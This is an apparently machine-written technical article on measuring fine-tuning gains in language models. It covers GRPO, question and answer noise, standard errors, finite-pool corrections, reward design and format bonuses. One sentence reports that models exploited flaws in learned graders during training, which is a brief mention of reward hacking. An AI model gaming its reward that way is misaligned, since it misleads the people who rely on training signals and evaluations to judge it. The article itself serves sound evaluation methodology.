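# Measuring gains from fine-tuning language models: evaluation noise, finite question pools and headroom-normalised metrics

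## What a fine-tuning gain measures and why a repeat gives a different number

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model on a narrower task, after its initial training on general text. A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far, and it generates text by drawing one token after another from those probabilities. Fine-tuning adjusts the numerical parameters that determine the probabilities so that good answers to some kind of question become more likely. To test whether it worked, researchers give the model the same questions before and after fine-tuning, grade the answers, and report the rise in the average grade, which is called the gain.

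Here, the base model is the model before the fine-tuning under study, and the fine-tuned model is the same model after it. The base model may already have had other training of the same kind.

A fine-tuning gain is an estimate of how much a training recipe improves a model, and a second team that repeated the study faithfully would almost certainly report a different number. Explaining the difference requires a rough understanding of how the training and grading work.

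### Two ways to fine-tune

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on demonstrations, which are questions paired with answers written by people or sometimes by another model. For each token in a demonstration, the training procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. The model learns to continue a text the way the demonstrations do, without generating any text itself during this training.

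In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers. A grader gives each answer a numerical reward, and the update makes well-rewarded answers more likely and badly rewarded ones less likely. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) puts SFT and reinforcement learning into one formula. Each token contributes the parameter change that would make it more probable, multiplied by a weight. The weight is always 1 in SFT, but in reinforcement learning it depends on the reward and can be negative, which pushes the token's probability down.

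The grader may be a model trained on people's preferences between answers, or a fixed check, such as a unit test for code or a comparison with a known solution. Practice has shifted towards fixed checks. *G3PO* (2026) attributes the shift to flaws in the learned graders, which models had exploited during training, and to there being little dispute about which answers are correct in a field like mathematics.

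The common algorithm for training on such checks is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second network, typically about as large as the model, to predict how much reward to expect, so that an answer counts as good only if it beats the prediction. GRPO does without the second network. The model writes a group of answers to each question (64 of them in *DeepSeekMath*), and the group's average reward takes the place of the prediction. The weight on an answer, which the literature calls its advantage, is

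advantage = (reward of this answer − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

and every token in the answer gets the same weight. Suppose the model writes eight answers and the checker accepts one. The group's mean is 0.125 and its standard deviation about 0.33, so the accepted answer gets a weight of +2.65 and each rejected one −0.38. If the checker had accepted four of the eight, the weights would be +1 and −1. A lone success therefore pulls harder than one success among many. Some researchers regard this as a distortion, and Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a variant that leaves out the division, at the price of learning less from hard questions that the model almost never gets right. GRPO also limits how far one update can move the model, and often adds a penalty for drifting away from a frozen earlier copy. *Automating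 Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) calls GRPO "a natural default" for training on fixed checks, because a checker's verdict is often available only once the whole answer exists.

When all answers in a group earn the same reward, each answer's difference from the group mean is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. *TLA-Prover* (2026), a project on generating specifications in the formal language TLA+, ran GRPO with four answers per question and a limit of 768 tokens. The limit cut off every answer, so all of them got the same minimum reward and training stalled. A gain of zero after such a run reflects the token limit and is almost no evidence about reinforcement learning.

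### From graded answers to a gain

Researchers measure a fine-tuning gain on an evaluation pool, a set of questions that were not used in training. The model answers each question once or several times, and a grader gives each answer a reward. The reward may be binary, 1 for right and 0 for wrong, or graded, with partial credit. The model's score is the mean over the pool of its average reward on each question. The gain is the fine-tuned model's score minus the reference model's score on the same pool, usually stated in points, where one point is a hundredth of the reward scale.

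The size of a gain depends on which model it is measured against. Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained a small model to diagnose faults in synthetic AI training jobs, using supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on 1,200 demonstrations, GRPO, or both. On a pool of 200 hard tasks, with partial credit and three answers per task, the mean reward was 0.309 for the base model, 0.325 after GRPO alone, 0.828 after SFT, and 0.830 after SFT followed by GRPO. SFT followed by GRPO therefore gains 52 points over the base model but only 0.2 points over the SFT model. Both figures are correct, but only the second is relevant to whether the GRPO stage was worth running. Sagtani and Garg suspect that tied scores partly explain why the second gain is so small. Of the 160 hard tasks on which the SFT model still fell short of full marks,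 95 had three answers with identical scores, and such groups give GRPO no learning signal. They did not test this hypothesis.

In a smaller, made-up example, a pool has 200 questions, the reward is 1 or 0, and each model answers each question once.

| | Fine-tuned model right | Fine-tuned model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model right | 102 | 18 | 120 |
| Base model wrong | 30 | 50 | 80 |
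| Total | 132 | 68 | 200 |

The base model scores 120/200 = 0.60 and the fine-tuned model 132/200 = 0.66, a gain of 6 points. (A press release might call it a 10 per cent improvement, which is the same result divided by 0.60.)

The 6-point gain is also the mean of the paired differences, each of which is the fine-tuned model's reward on a question minus the base model's reward on the same question. In the invented example, the difference is +1 on 30 questions, −1 on 18 and 0 on the remaining 152, so the mean is (30 − 18)/200 = 0.06. The gain comes entirely from the 48 questions on which the models disagree, where the fine-tuned model has 12 more successes than the base model. Published scores of 0.60 and 0.66 would not show that the fine-tuned model failed 18 questions the base model had answered correctly. The scores would be the same if it had kept all 120 of the base model's successes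 and added 12 more, which would be a rather different finding.

### What could come out differently

Suppose a second team repeats this invented study from the beginning. Would it find 6 points again?

A repeat of the evaluation might use 200 other questions of the same kind. Some questions suit one model better than the other, and a new set would have a different mix. This is question noise, or "data noise" in some papers. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) illustrates it with 100 true-or-false questions, of which one model gets a random 50 right and another a random 52. Even if both models always give the same answer to the same question, the number right would typically vary by about 5 from one set of 100 to the next, so a lead of 2 is very weak evidence that one model is better.

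Whether a repeat should use new questions depends on what the study is about. NIST's report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed list of questions from accuracy across the broader universe of similar questions, and notes that two models may differ significantly on the first but not on the second. Sometimes the fixed list is itself the target, as in Wang's example of a driving theory test whose questions are public. But most people who read about a gain want to know how the model will do on new questions, so for them the uncertainty in the gain should include all of the question noise.

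The team could also ask the same 200 questions again. A model that draws its tokens at random may solve a question on one attempt and fail on the next. This is answer noise, which Wang calls prediction noise. In the study by Sagtani and Garg, the untrained base model scored 0.311 on the hard tasks in the pilot and 0.309 in the main run, presumably because it had written new answers. That shift is about as large as the 0.2-point gap between their two best arms. The comparison is slightly unfair, because those arms differed on only 17 of the 200 tasks, but it gives a sense of how small a 0.2-point gap is.

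Training is another source of variation. If the same recipe is run with a different random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices, the training examples come in a different order and, in reinforcement learning, different answers are rewarded, so the resulting model is slightly different. This run noise cannot be measured in a study that trains each arm only once, as Sagtani and Garg did and as the invented study does.

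The last source of variation is the evaluation protocol, the settings used to score a model: the wording of the prompt, the randomness of the sampling, the token limit, the program that extracts the final answer from the text, the grader, the software and the hardware. If the first team did not record these settings, the second will have to guess them, and its gain may differ for that reason alone.

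### Noise, bias and the standard error

Statistics has a standard way to describe how far an estimate would wander over such repetitions. It begins with the spread inside the one study that exists. For n questions with rewards r₁ to rₙ and sample mean r̄, the sample variance is

s² = [(r₁ − r̄)² + … + (rₙ − r̄)²] / (n − 1)

and its square root s is the standard deviation, which describes how much the reward varies from question to question. The standard error describes something else, namely how much the mean would vary from study to study. If the questions are independent draws from a large population, it is

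SE = s / √n

which for binary rewards is very nearly √(r̄(1 − r̄)/n). Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends printing it next to every score, together with the number of questions. The same formula applies to a gain if one puts the paired differences in place of the rewards.

The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so four times as many questions only halve it. With very few questions the score is close to useless. An early version of the evaluation in *TLA-Prover* had six questions, so one answer changing from wrong to right moved the score by 16.7 points. At a pass rate of one half, the standard error was about 20 points, compared with 5 points for 100 questions.

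The 95% confidence interval is usually calculated as the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Over very many studies, 95% of the intervals computed this way would contain the true value, provided that all the assumptions behind them hold. This does not mean that a particular interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value, a belief that *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* lists as a common fallacy.

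*On variation and uncertainty* cites a result of Cumming and colleagues that the mean of a replication falls inside the first study's 95% interval in only about 83% of cases. The rate is below 95% because the second study has noise of its own. The difference between two equally noisy means has a standard error √2 times as large as that of either mean, so the interval extends only 1.96/√2 ≈ 1.39 standard errors of the difference to each side, and a normal distribution has about 83% of its mass within that range. About one faithful repeat in six will therefore fall outside the interval even when nobody has made a mistake.

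All of this concerns noise, the part of the error that varies between repetitions and shrinks with more data of the right kind. More questions will not reduce run noise, and a standard error computed from the rewards of two finished models leaves out the variation between training runs.

Bias is an error that stays the same however much data one collects. An early version of the benchmark by Sagtani and Garg leaked answers through information in the prompt, and a simple keyword rule scored a perfect 1.000 on it. After they had closed the leak, the same rule scored 0.296. Ten times as many leaky questions would have given a smaller standard error around a meaningless score. The two kinds of error combine as

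mean squared error = bias² + SE²

With a bias of 2 points and a standard error of 3, the typical error is √13, or about 3.6 points. A hundred times as many questions would cut the standard error to 0.3 and leave the typical error at just over 2.

A gain is the difference between two models' scores, so a grader that takes 3 points from both leaves it unchanged. Bias distorts the gain when it affects one model more than the other. For instance, if the grader accepts only answers in a certain format and fine-tuning happened to teach that format, the measured gain includes the effect of learning the format, and a confidence interval won't show this.

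Anyone who runs or judges such a comparison therefore has a series of decisions to take, roughly in this order:

1. which questions the claim is about, and how much of the noise comes from them and how much from the sampled answers;
2. whether the reward measures what the task is meant to measure;
3. how many times to train each arm in order to see the run noise;
4. how many questions, answers and training runs the study can afford, and what size of gain it could then detect;
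5. which evaluation settings to fix beforehand;
6. how to compute an interval for the gain;
7. whether to divide the gain by the headroom, the room the reference model had left to improve, and what interval to put on the result;
8. how to choose among several checkpoints, methods or tasks without rewarding luck;
9. how strong a claim to make at the end.

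## Separate the noise of questions from the noise of sampled answers

### What the pool stands for

The standard error of a gain depends on whether the claim is about only the questions in the pool or about a wider population of similar questions. For the broader claim, Miller treats a benchmark's questions as random draws from an unseen, infinite "super-population" and aims to estimate the mean score over that population.

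If we want to measure performance only on the questions in the pool, there is no question noise, because a repeat would use the same questions. Only the answers would vary, and the error from that approaches zero as the number of answers per question grows. If the pool is a sample from a larger set, a repeat would draw new questions, and we can't learn how the model would do on those by sampling more answers to the old ones.

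The ordinary standard error, s/√n, applies when the questions are a sample from a larger pool. It is too large when the list of questions is fixed. When NIST compared models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, this formula gave much wider intervals than a method designed for a fixed list.

The opposite mistake, leaving out question noise, is worse because it makes a result look more certain than it is. Wang criticises the published confidence intervals for Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work with fewer than 100 tasks, because they include only answer noise. Such intervals suit claims about those particular tasks, which few readers care about.

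The super-population is a convenient fiction, because benchmark questions are rarely drawn at random. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026), a paper on detecting whether a compressed model has lost accuracy, notes that people may have picked the questions by hand. At best, the population is then the questions that the same people would have written and kept by the same procedure. Even that interpretation fails if the model trained on the pool's own questions, because it would not have trained on the new ones.

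### How the variance splits

Suppose m(x) is the average reward a model would get over endlessly many answers to question x, and μ is the average of m(x) over all questions. The reward A for a single answer is then

A = μ + (m(x) − μ) + (A − m(x))

The first bracket is how much easier or harder than average the question is for this model. The second is the luck of this one answer. On every question the luck averages out to zero, so the two brackets are uncorrelated and their variances add:

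Var(A) = Var(m(x)) + E[Var(A | x)]

where E stands for the average over questions. This is the law of total variance. The first term is the question variance and the second the answer variance.

For rewards of 1 or 0, m(x) is the probability p of a right answer, the answer variance on that question is p(1 − p), and the total variance depends only on the model's mean score. Two models that score 0.5 can split this total differently. If one always solves half of the questions and never solves the rest, its question variance is 0.25 and its answer variance is zero. If the other has an even chance on every question, its question variance is zero and its answer variance is 0.25. With one answer per question, both would show the same score and standard error, and the data would not distinguish them.

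Real tasks differ in this way. NIST describes two tasks, solving word problems about small tables and judging whether arguments are logically valid, on which a group of models scored about 83% on average. Compared with the logic task, the models answered the table problems more consistently when asked the same question again, but their results varied more from question to question.

For a gain, the law applies to the paired difference between the fine-tuned model's reward F and the base model's reward B:

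Var(F − B) = Var(m_F(x) − m_B(x)) + E[Var(F | x)] + E[Var(B | x)]

Pairing reduces only the first term, the question noise. If both models do badly on the same questions, m_F and m_B rise and fall together and most of the question noise cancels. *When LLMs get significantly worse* compares this with testing the same patients before and after a treatment, where it would be wrong to add the two variances as if the measurements were independent. The two answer variances do add, because each model samples its answers independently of the other.

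In the invented example, the models disagree on 48 of 200 questions and the gain is 0.06, so the paired variance per question is 48/200 − 0.06² = 0.236. Adding the two models' separate variances instead gives 0.240 + 0.224 = 0.464. Pairing therefore cuts the standard error of the gain from 4.8 points to 3.4 without requiring more data.

Estimating how much of the 0.236 is answer noise requires at least two answers per question from each model. When a model answers a question twice, the two rewards differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the answer variance, so half the disagreement rate over the pool estimates the average answer variance. Suppose each model's two rewards differ on 36 of the 200 questions, or 18%. Each model then has an answer variance of 0.09, so answer noise accounts for 0.18 of the variance in the paired difference, and the remaining 0.056 is question variance.

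The noise from sampled answers is better estimated from the rewards on each question than from the variance of the scores across five runs of the whole evaluation. Wang simulated both methods with 100 questions and five answers to each, and the estimate from the five scores had about 500 times the variance of the estimate from the rewards on each question. Five scores are a very small sample and give far less information about how much answers vary than the individual rewards do.

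The average of K answers to a question still contains some sampling noise, so the variance of these averages across questions overstates the question variance. The excess is the answer variance divided by K, and subtracting it corrects the estimate. This correction matters most for paired differences, where the question variance is small. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, Wang found that with five answers per question the uncorrected estimate had a relative error of 70%, even after resampling to 2,000 questions. Adding questions does not remove this bias, because it depends on the number of answers per question.

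### Scoring a random part of a larger pool

A fixed list and an infinite population are the two ends of a range. Suppose a benchmark has N = 500 questions, the budget covers n = 200 of them, picked at random, and the aim is to estimate the mean over all 500. The sample already contains 40% of the target, so it cannot miss by as much as a sample from an endless supply. The standard error shrinks by the finite population correction:

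√(1 − n/N) = √(1 − 200/500) = √0.6 ≈ 0.77

The factor is zero when n = N. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026), which studies how well a random subset can replace a full benchmark, uses √((N − n)/(N − 1)) instead. The two versions correspond to slightly different definitions of the variance, and the difference is negligible when 200 of 500 questions are sampled.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) provides evidence that the correction matters on real results. One of its benchmarks, GSM-Symbolic, turns school mathematics problems into templates and generates many variants of each. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems, each from a different template in a pool of 250, and compared each draw's score with the score on the whole pool. The scores had a standard deviation of 2.65 points, but the uncorrected standard error was about 3.4, so the nominal 95% intervals contained the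 pool's score in 99% of the draws.

Qiu also predicted how much the spread would grow if the same number of questions came from fewer sources. Without the finite-population terms, these predictions were off by 13 to 21% on GSM-Symbolic. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from real software projects, the errors were 25 to 35% for samples of 40 tasks.

People misuse the correction when they apply it to claims about questions outside the pool. When an evaluation scores all 500 questions, the correction factor is zero because the choice of questions adds no error to the score on those 500. This zero is not evidence about the model's ability on other questions.

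A less obvious misuse is to apply the factor to the whole standard error. Scoring more of the pool removes question noise, but each answer is as random as before. With V_q for the question variance, V_a for the answer variance and K answers per question, the standard error is

SE = √( [ (1 − n/N) · V_q + V_a / K ] / n )

The fixed list is the case N = n, and the infinite population is the limit as N grows. If the 200 questions in the invented example were a random sample from a pool of 500, and the claim concerned only that pool, the bracket would be 0.6 × 0.056 + 0.18 = 0.214 and the standard error 3.3 points. Multiplying the original 3.4 by 0.77 would give 2.7, which is too small because it also shrinks the answer noise. Qiu could leave out the answer term for SWE-bench Verified only because the target was a table of recorded results, with one fixed outcome per task.

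### How large the two parts are

Wang measured question noise and answer noise for more than 100,000 pairs of models, using millions of graded answers across many benchmarks. The main analysis keeps only pairs whose scores lie within five standard errors of each other, because larger differences are clear without statistical analysis. At sampling temperatures between 0.7 and 1 (temperature controls how random the choice of each token is), the answer noise of a paired difference is usually larger than its question noise. Wang finds this unsurprising because current models learn from similar data by similar methods, so models of similar overall ability tend to succeed and fail on the same questions.

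For two models with scores near p, the total paired variance per question is close to p(1 − p), the same as a single model's variance. Wang explains this by assuming that both models have the same probability u of answering a given question correctly, and that u follows a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution across questions. This distribution has mean p and puts much of its weight near 0 and 1, so on most questions the models nearly always fail or nearly always succeed. The average of u(1 − u) is p(1 − p)/2, so half of each model's variance comes from sampling answers and half from differences between questions. In the paired difference, the question halves cancel because the models share u, and the answer halves add up to p(1 − p).

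As a rule of thumb, the standard error of a difference is about the same as the standard error of one score. If the two scores were independent, it would be √2 times as large. In the invented example, the two scores average 0.63, so the rule gives 0.63 × 0.37 = 0.233, close to the actual 0.236. Unlike in the theory, some question noise remains, as one would expect when fine-tuning helps on some kinds of question and hurts on others.

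In Wang's table, an unpaired comparison on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 Python problems, needs a difference of about 11 points to reach 1.96 standard errors. The formulas give nearly the same threshold, since 1.96 × √(2 × 0.25/164) is 10.8 points for two models that solve about half of the problems. Pairing alone lowers the threshold to about 8 points by the p(1 − p) rule. Combining pairing with averaging over many answers lowers it to between 2 and 4 points, depending on the models. A fine-tuning gain of 5 points on HumanEval could therefore be clear evidence or almost none, and you can't tell which from the two scores alone.

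Models from a training run are a more extreme case, because they are so alike. Wang's website lists the following standard errors for training curves on SWE-bench Verified and the related SWE-bench Pro, in points:

| | Tasks | One score, total | One score, question part | Difference, total | Difference, question part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 0.22 |
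| SWE-bench Pro | 731 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 0.25 |

On SWE-bench Verified, most of the error in a single score comes from the choice of tasks, and pairing removes nearly all of this error. The rest comes from sampling answers, and eight answers per task would reduce the standard error of a difference from 1.9 points to about 0.7.

The wobble in a training curve understates the uncertainty of a score. The curve plots the scores of successive checkpoints (saved copies of the model), and researchers often use its wobble to judge the noise. Every checkpoint is tested on the same 500 tasks, so if these happen to suit the model, every score is too high by roughly the same amount, which adds no wobble. The wobble reflects only answer noise, which is about 1.3 points per score, while the full standard error of a score is 2.2 points.

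The wobble is nearly sufficient for comparing two neighbouring checkpoints, since question noise of 0.22 points hardly matters. Wang accepts the practice where answer noise dominates, but the curve does not show whether it does. The start and end of a long run may differ much more than neighbouring checkpoints, and so may two training recipes. The choice of questions can then change the height of the rise without making the curve visibly rougher.

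Wang's findings have exceptions, several of which bear on fine-tuning. On multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, models that score near chance behave more like independent guessers, so the paired variance is larger than p(1 − p). Two systems on SWE-bench Verified departed from the pattern because they passed their answers through a deterministic filter instead of drawing a new one. Some Llama models gave more repetitive answers than their settings implied, probably because of a configuration fault, so they had more question noise. Models trained to imitate another model tended to spread their probability more widely than others with the same score. All of Wang's data come from tests that grade answers as correct or not, so the p(1 − p) rule is untested for rewards with partial credit.

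The figures also treat questions as independent, but SWE-bench tasks are not, because they come from only 12 software projects. The effect there may be small, since Qiu found that differences between projects accounted for only about 3% of the variance in outcomes for a typical system. The problem is severe on GSM-Symbolic. When Qiu drew 100 problems as ten variants of each of ten templates, the standard deviation of the score rose from 2.65 to 9.2 points, while the ordinary standard error stayed near 3.4. Averaging over sampled answers does not fix this, because ten versions of one problem are not much more informative than one.

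### What averaging over answers can achieve

The cheapest way to reduce answer noise is to let each model answer every question K times and use the average reward. For the invented example, with V_q = 0.056, V_a = 0.18 and 200 questions, the standard error of the gain in points is:

| Answers per question | New questions of the same kind | These 200 questions only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
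| 2 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 32 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| no limit | 1.7 | 0 |

Eight answers per question reduce the error for new questions from 3.4 to 2.0 points. Another 24 reduce it by only about 0.2 points more, because the question variance keeps it from falling below 1.7. Miller's general rule is that more answers stop being worthwhile once V_a/K is much smaller than V_q. In Miller's example of a single model whose success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, two answers per question cut the variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number can cut it by more than two thirds.

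The standard error has to come from the 200 question averages. Treating all 1,600 rewards per model as separate questions in s/√n violates the assumption of independent draws and makes the standard error too small whenever questions differ in difficulty.

Averaging also defines performance as the expected reward of one randomly drawn answer. Wang recommends this measure for most controlled experiments but gives cases where it misleads. Suppose the base model has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly and the fine-tuned model has a 90% chance. The measured gain is 30 points, but a user who samples many answers and takes the most common one would get nearly everything right with either model.

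Fine-tuning can even do harm that doesn't show up in the average. Suppose the base model solves every problem with probability 0.1, while the fine-tuned model always solves half of the problems and never the others. The mean rises from 0.1 to 0.5. But if the user has a reliable checker and can make many attempts, the base model eventually solves every problem and the fine-tuned model only half. Wang notes that post-training can trade away diversity in this way. Also, with enough answers, any consistent difference becomes statistically significant, however small, so researchers need a separate standard for whether the gain is large enough to matter.

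### Thirty problems, scored three times

A July 2026 experiment can be used to check the theory. In *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*, Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov (2026) trained a small model on its own majority answers, without access to the correct ones. Their tests included the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), scored by average accuracy over 32 sampled answers per problem (avg@32). They then scored the same models twice more with different sampling seeds. The models and problems stayed the same, so only answer noise could change the scores.

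Under Wang's Beta model, the answer variance of a single model is p(1 − p)/2, so the scores should have a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/2 / (30 × 32)).

| Model | Three scores | Observed standard deviation | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 32.5, 33.5, 34.0 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Trained on the AIME problems themselves | 44.6, 46.5, 44.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Trained on other mathematics problems | 41.7, 40.3, 41.0 | 0.7 | 1.1 |

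The agreement is about as good as one could hope for, given that a standard deviation computed from three scores can easily be 0.5 or 1.5 times the true one. If all 30 problems had been equally hard for the model, the prediction would have been 1.5 or 1.6, which fits less well.

Gkountouras and colleagues conclude that differences of a point or less on 30 problems are within evaluation noise. That threshold is sensible for a claim about those 30 problems but much too low for a claim about competition mathematics, which must also allow for how the gain varies when the problems are resampled. In their resampling analysis, the model trained on other problems gained 9.2 points over the base model, with a 95% interval from 2.8 to 16.7, which implies a standard error of about 3.5 points. An answer noise of 1.1 points in each of the two models gives a combined answer noise of 1.6 points in the gain.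 Subtracting the square of that from the square of the standard error leaves a question noise of about 3 points, roughly twice the answer noise.

This is the reverse of Wang's usual pattern, but only because the model answered each problem 32 times. With one answer per problem, answer noise would have been √32 times as large, or about 9 points, and would have been the main source of noise. Narrowing the interval much further would require more problems, since having the model solve the same 30 another thousand times would hardly help.

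### Why temperature zero does not help

At temperature zero a model always picks the most probable next token, so in principle it gives the same answer every time. This removes the noise from sampling answers, but the score still depends on which questions were chosen. A researcher who repeats the evaluation and sees the same score may therefore wrongly conclude that no noise is left.

Setting the temperature to zero turns answer noise into question noise. In Miller's example of true-or-false questions, the chance of a right answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1. With ordinary sampling, the answer variance is 1/6 and the question variance is 1/12, for a total of 1/4. At temperature zero, the model is right on every question where its chance exceeded one half and wrong on all others, so the answer variance is zero and the question variance is 1/4. The total is unchanged, but repeated answers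 can no longer reduce any of it, so the lowest variance attainable on the same questions has tripled from 1/12 to 1/4.

Wang observed the same exchange in real models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Most of the noise in paired differences was answer noise at a temperature of 0.8 and question noise at 0.2, while the total stayed the same. If this happened in the invented example, the standard error for any claim about new questions would stay at 3.4 points however often the models answered.

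The temperature setting can also change the score. If the chances of a correct answer in Miller's example run from 1/3 to 1 instead, the mean score is 0.67 with ordinary sampling and 0.75 at temperature zero. A gain measured at temperature zero may therefore be larger or smaller than the gain users see at other settings. *When LLMs get significantly worse* points out that rounding errors in the computation can make the output vary even at temperature zero.

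For questions that a model answers in a single token, such as multiple choice without written reasoning, Miller recommends using the probability the model assigns to the right option as the reward. This removes the answer noise completely and leaves the question variance, which is 1/12 in the first example. It does not work when the model reasons at length before answering, as most models now fine-tuned on mathematics or code do. For those models, the remedy is to sample several answers to each question, using the same temperature that people will use with the model.

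## Check what the task's reward actually measures

In the invented example, a gain of one point means two more right answers. Many tasks use other rewards, for which a point means something different. Anyone judging a gain should first find the reward formula.

### What one point of gain is worth

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, test whether AI systems improve with experience on six tasks, each with its own reward. In one task the system repairs software bugs and has 40 steps for each. A successful repair earns

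reward = 1 − (steps used − 1)/40

and a failure earns 0. A repair in the first step is worth 1 and a repair in step 21 is worth 0.5. A system that already repairs every bug could gain 10 points by working four steps faster, without repairing anything new. In a task about querying a database, every exploratory query costs 1/15 of the reward. A right answer after all 15 permitted queries earns 0, the same as a wrong answer.

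Some rewards have no natural perfect score. In the poker task, the reward is profit per hand in big blinds (the larger of the two forced opening bets). Both players start every hand with 100 big blinds, so a single hand can shift the average over 120 hands by 0.83. The most profitable system won 2.9 big blinds per hand, with a standard error of 0.24 over five runs. In the sales forecasting task, the reward is 1 minus the total error as a share of total sales. Forecasting zero for everything earns 0, but large overestimates can push the reward below zero without limit, so one bad forecast can cancel many good ones.

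The reward also depends on how partially correct answers are scored. *Reason-RFT* (2025), a visual reasoning project, compared three schemes for a task in which the model predicts a sequence of transformations. One scheme gave credit only for full matches, one also gave some credit for partial matches, and one deducted points for partial matches.

| Reward | Variance for mean p | Ties between two models on a question | One point of gain on 200 questions |
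|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | p(1 − p) | very common | two more right answers |
| Partial credit from 0 to 1 | at most p(1 − p) | fewer, if there are many levels | two more full answers, or small improvements on many |
| Right or wrong, plus 0.1 for format | close to that of right or wrong | fewer, because format breaks some | two more right answers, or 20 more in the required format |
| Step efficiency, 40 steps | at most p(1 − p) | mostly when both fail | two more first-step solutions, or 0.4 steps saved on every task |
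| Profit | depends on the stakes | depends on the game | depends on the currency |
| Grade from 1 to 7 by a judge model | at most (7 − p)(p − 1) | common near the top | depends on the judge's instructions |

### Less variance does not always make a gain easier to detect

If a reward r lies between 0 and 1, then r² is never larger than r. The average of r² is therefore at most p, the mean reward, and

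Var(r) = E[r²] − p² ≤ p − p² = p(1 − p)

For rewards between 0 and 1 with mean p, the variance is at most p(1 − p), and it reaches that bound only if every reward is exactly 0 or 1. Right-or-wrong grading therefore has the largest variance possible for a given mean, and partial credit can only reduce it. For rewards between a and b, the bound is (b − p)(p − a).

Partial credit does not necessarily make a gain easier to detect. Detection depends on the ratio of the gain to its standard error, which in the invented example is 6/3.4, or about 1.75. Halving every reward would halve both the gain and the standard error, leaving the ratio unchanged.

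Suppose the grader now gives half credit for near misses. All 30 questions that the fine-tuned model newly solves were near misses for the base model, the 18 it newly fails earn no credit, and the models still tie on the other 152. The gain changes sign, to (30 × 0.5 − 18)/200, or −1.5 points, and its standard error falls to 2.5 points. Both gains are correct, because the fine-tuned model gives more right answers but its new failures are worse than the ones it repaired.

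Partial credit can also help. Suppose the 48 questions on which the models disagree keep their original rewards, and the fine-tuned model gets half credit on 20 of the 50 questions that both models failed. The gain rises to 11 points and the standard error to 3.6, a ratio of about 3.1. The gain is much easier to detect, even though the variance of the paired difference is slightly larger, because the reward now includes progress that previously scored zero. Whether that progress should count depends on how useful a half-right answer is to the user, and researchers should decide this before they see the results.

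### Coarse rewards produce ties

With right-or-wrong grading, a score on B questions can only move in steps of 1/B, so two different models can easily get the same score. Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, calculated how often such ties occur. Evolution strategies are a training method that needs no gradients. The program tries a small random change to the model's parameters and the opposite change, then moves towards whichever version earns more reward. If the two versions tie, the pair gives no information about which way to move.

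For two versions of about equal accuracy p, whose successes have correlation ρ across questions, the probability of a tie is approximately

q ≈ 1/√(4πB · p(1 − p)(1 − ρ))

Cho and Han checked this on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with three models from the Qwen2.5 family. The versions tied in 49.5% of pairs with four questions per batch, the worst case, and in 12.5% with 32, the best case. The formula was off by 2 percentage points on average. Versions almost never tie under a finer reward, the log-probability that the model assigns to the correct answer.

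The same formula, 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ), applies to an evaluation, where it gives the variance of the paired difference between two equally good models. In the invented example this is about 0.24, so the two models would tie exactly on about 6% of pools of 200 questions and 18% of pools of 20. Models that are more alike tie more often, so an unchanged score on a small pool is weak evidence that fine-tuning did nothing.

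Ties were too rare to explain why training collapsed with two pairs per update. With 16 questions per batch, the 1.5-billion-parameter model tied on 19% of pairs, so both pairs would tie in only about 4% of updates. Cho and Han traced the collapse to a step that divided the reward differences by their standard deviation, much as GRPO does. With only two pairs, this division makes every update the same size, however small the difference in reward. When they removed the division, accuracy on validation questions rose to about 0.55.

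Replacing a coarse reward with the log-probability of the reference answer makes the reward finer-grained, but also changes what it measures. A model may assign more probability to the reference answer without getting more questions right.

### Format bonuses can look like learning

Many training recipes reward the format of an answer as well as its correctness. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reward that adds the two with equal weight. The format part requires the model to put its reasoning between designated tags. The training code in *SATQuest* (2025), a project on logic problems, includes a reward of 0.25 for each of four tags, whether or not the answer is right.

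Even a small bonus for formatting can distort a measured gain. Suppose the bonus is 0.1 and fine-tuning raises the share of answers in the required format from 20% to 100%. The mean bonus rises from 0.02 to 0.10, which adds 8 points to the score even if the model gets no more answers right.

This gain would look excellent in a significance test. If correctness does not change, the paired difference is 0.1 on 160 questions and 0 on the other 40, for a mean gain of 8 points. The standard deviation of the differences is 0.04, so the standard error of the gain is 0.28 points and the gain is 28 standard errors from zero. If the fine-tuned model also has its original 6-point gain in correctness, the total gain is 14 points, more than half of it from format.

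Training on format can also increase measured correctness. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports that rewarding only the format improved a small mathematics model's result on MATH500 by about 29%, although rewarding correctness improved it more. One reason is that a grading program has to find the final answer in the text before checking it. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) estimates that, for four models trained on mathematics, a change of format accounted for 82% of the gain such programs measured on multiple-choice tests.

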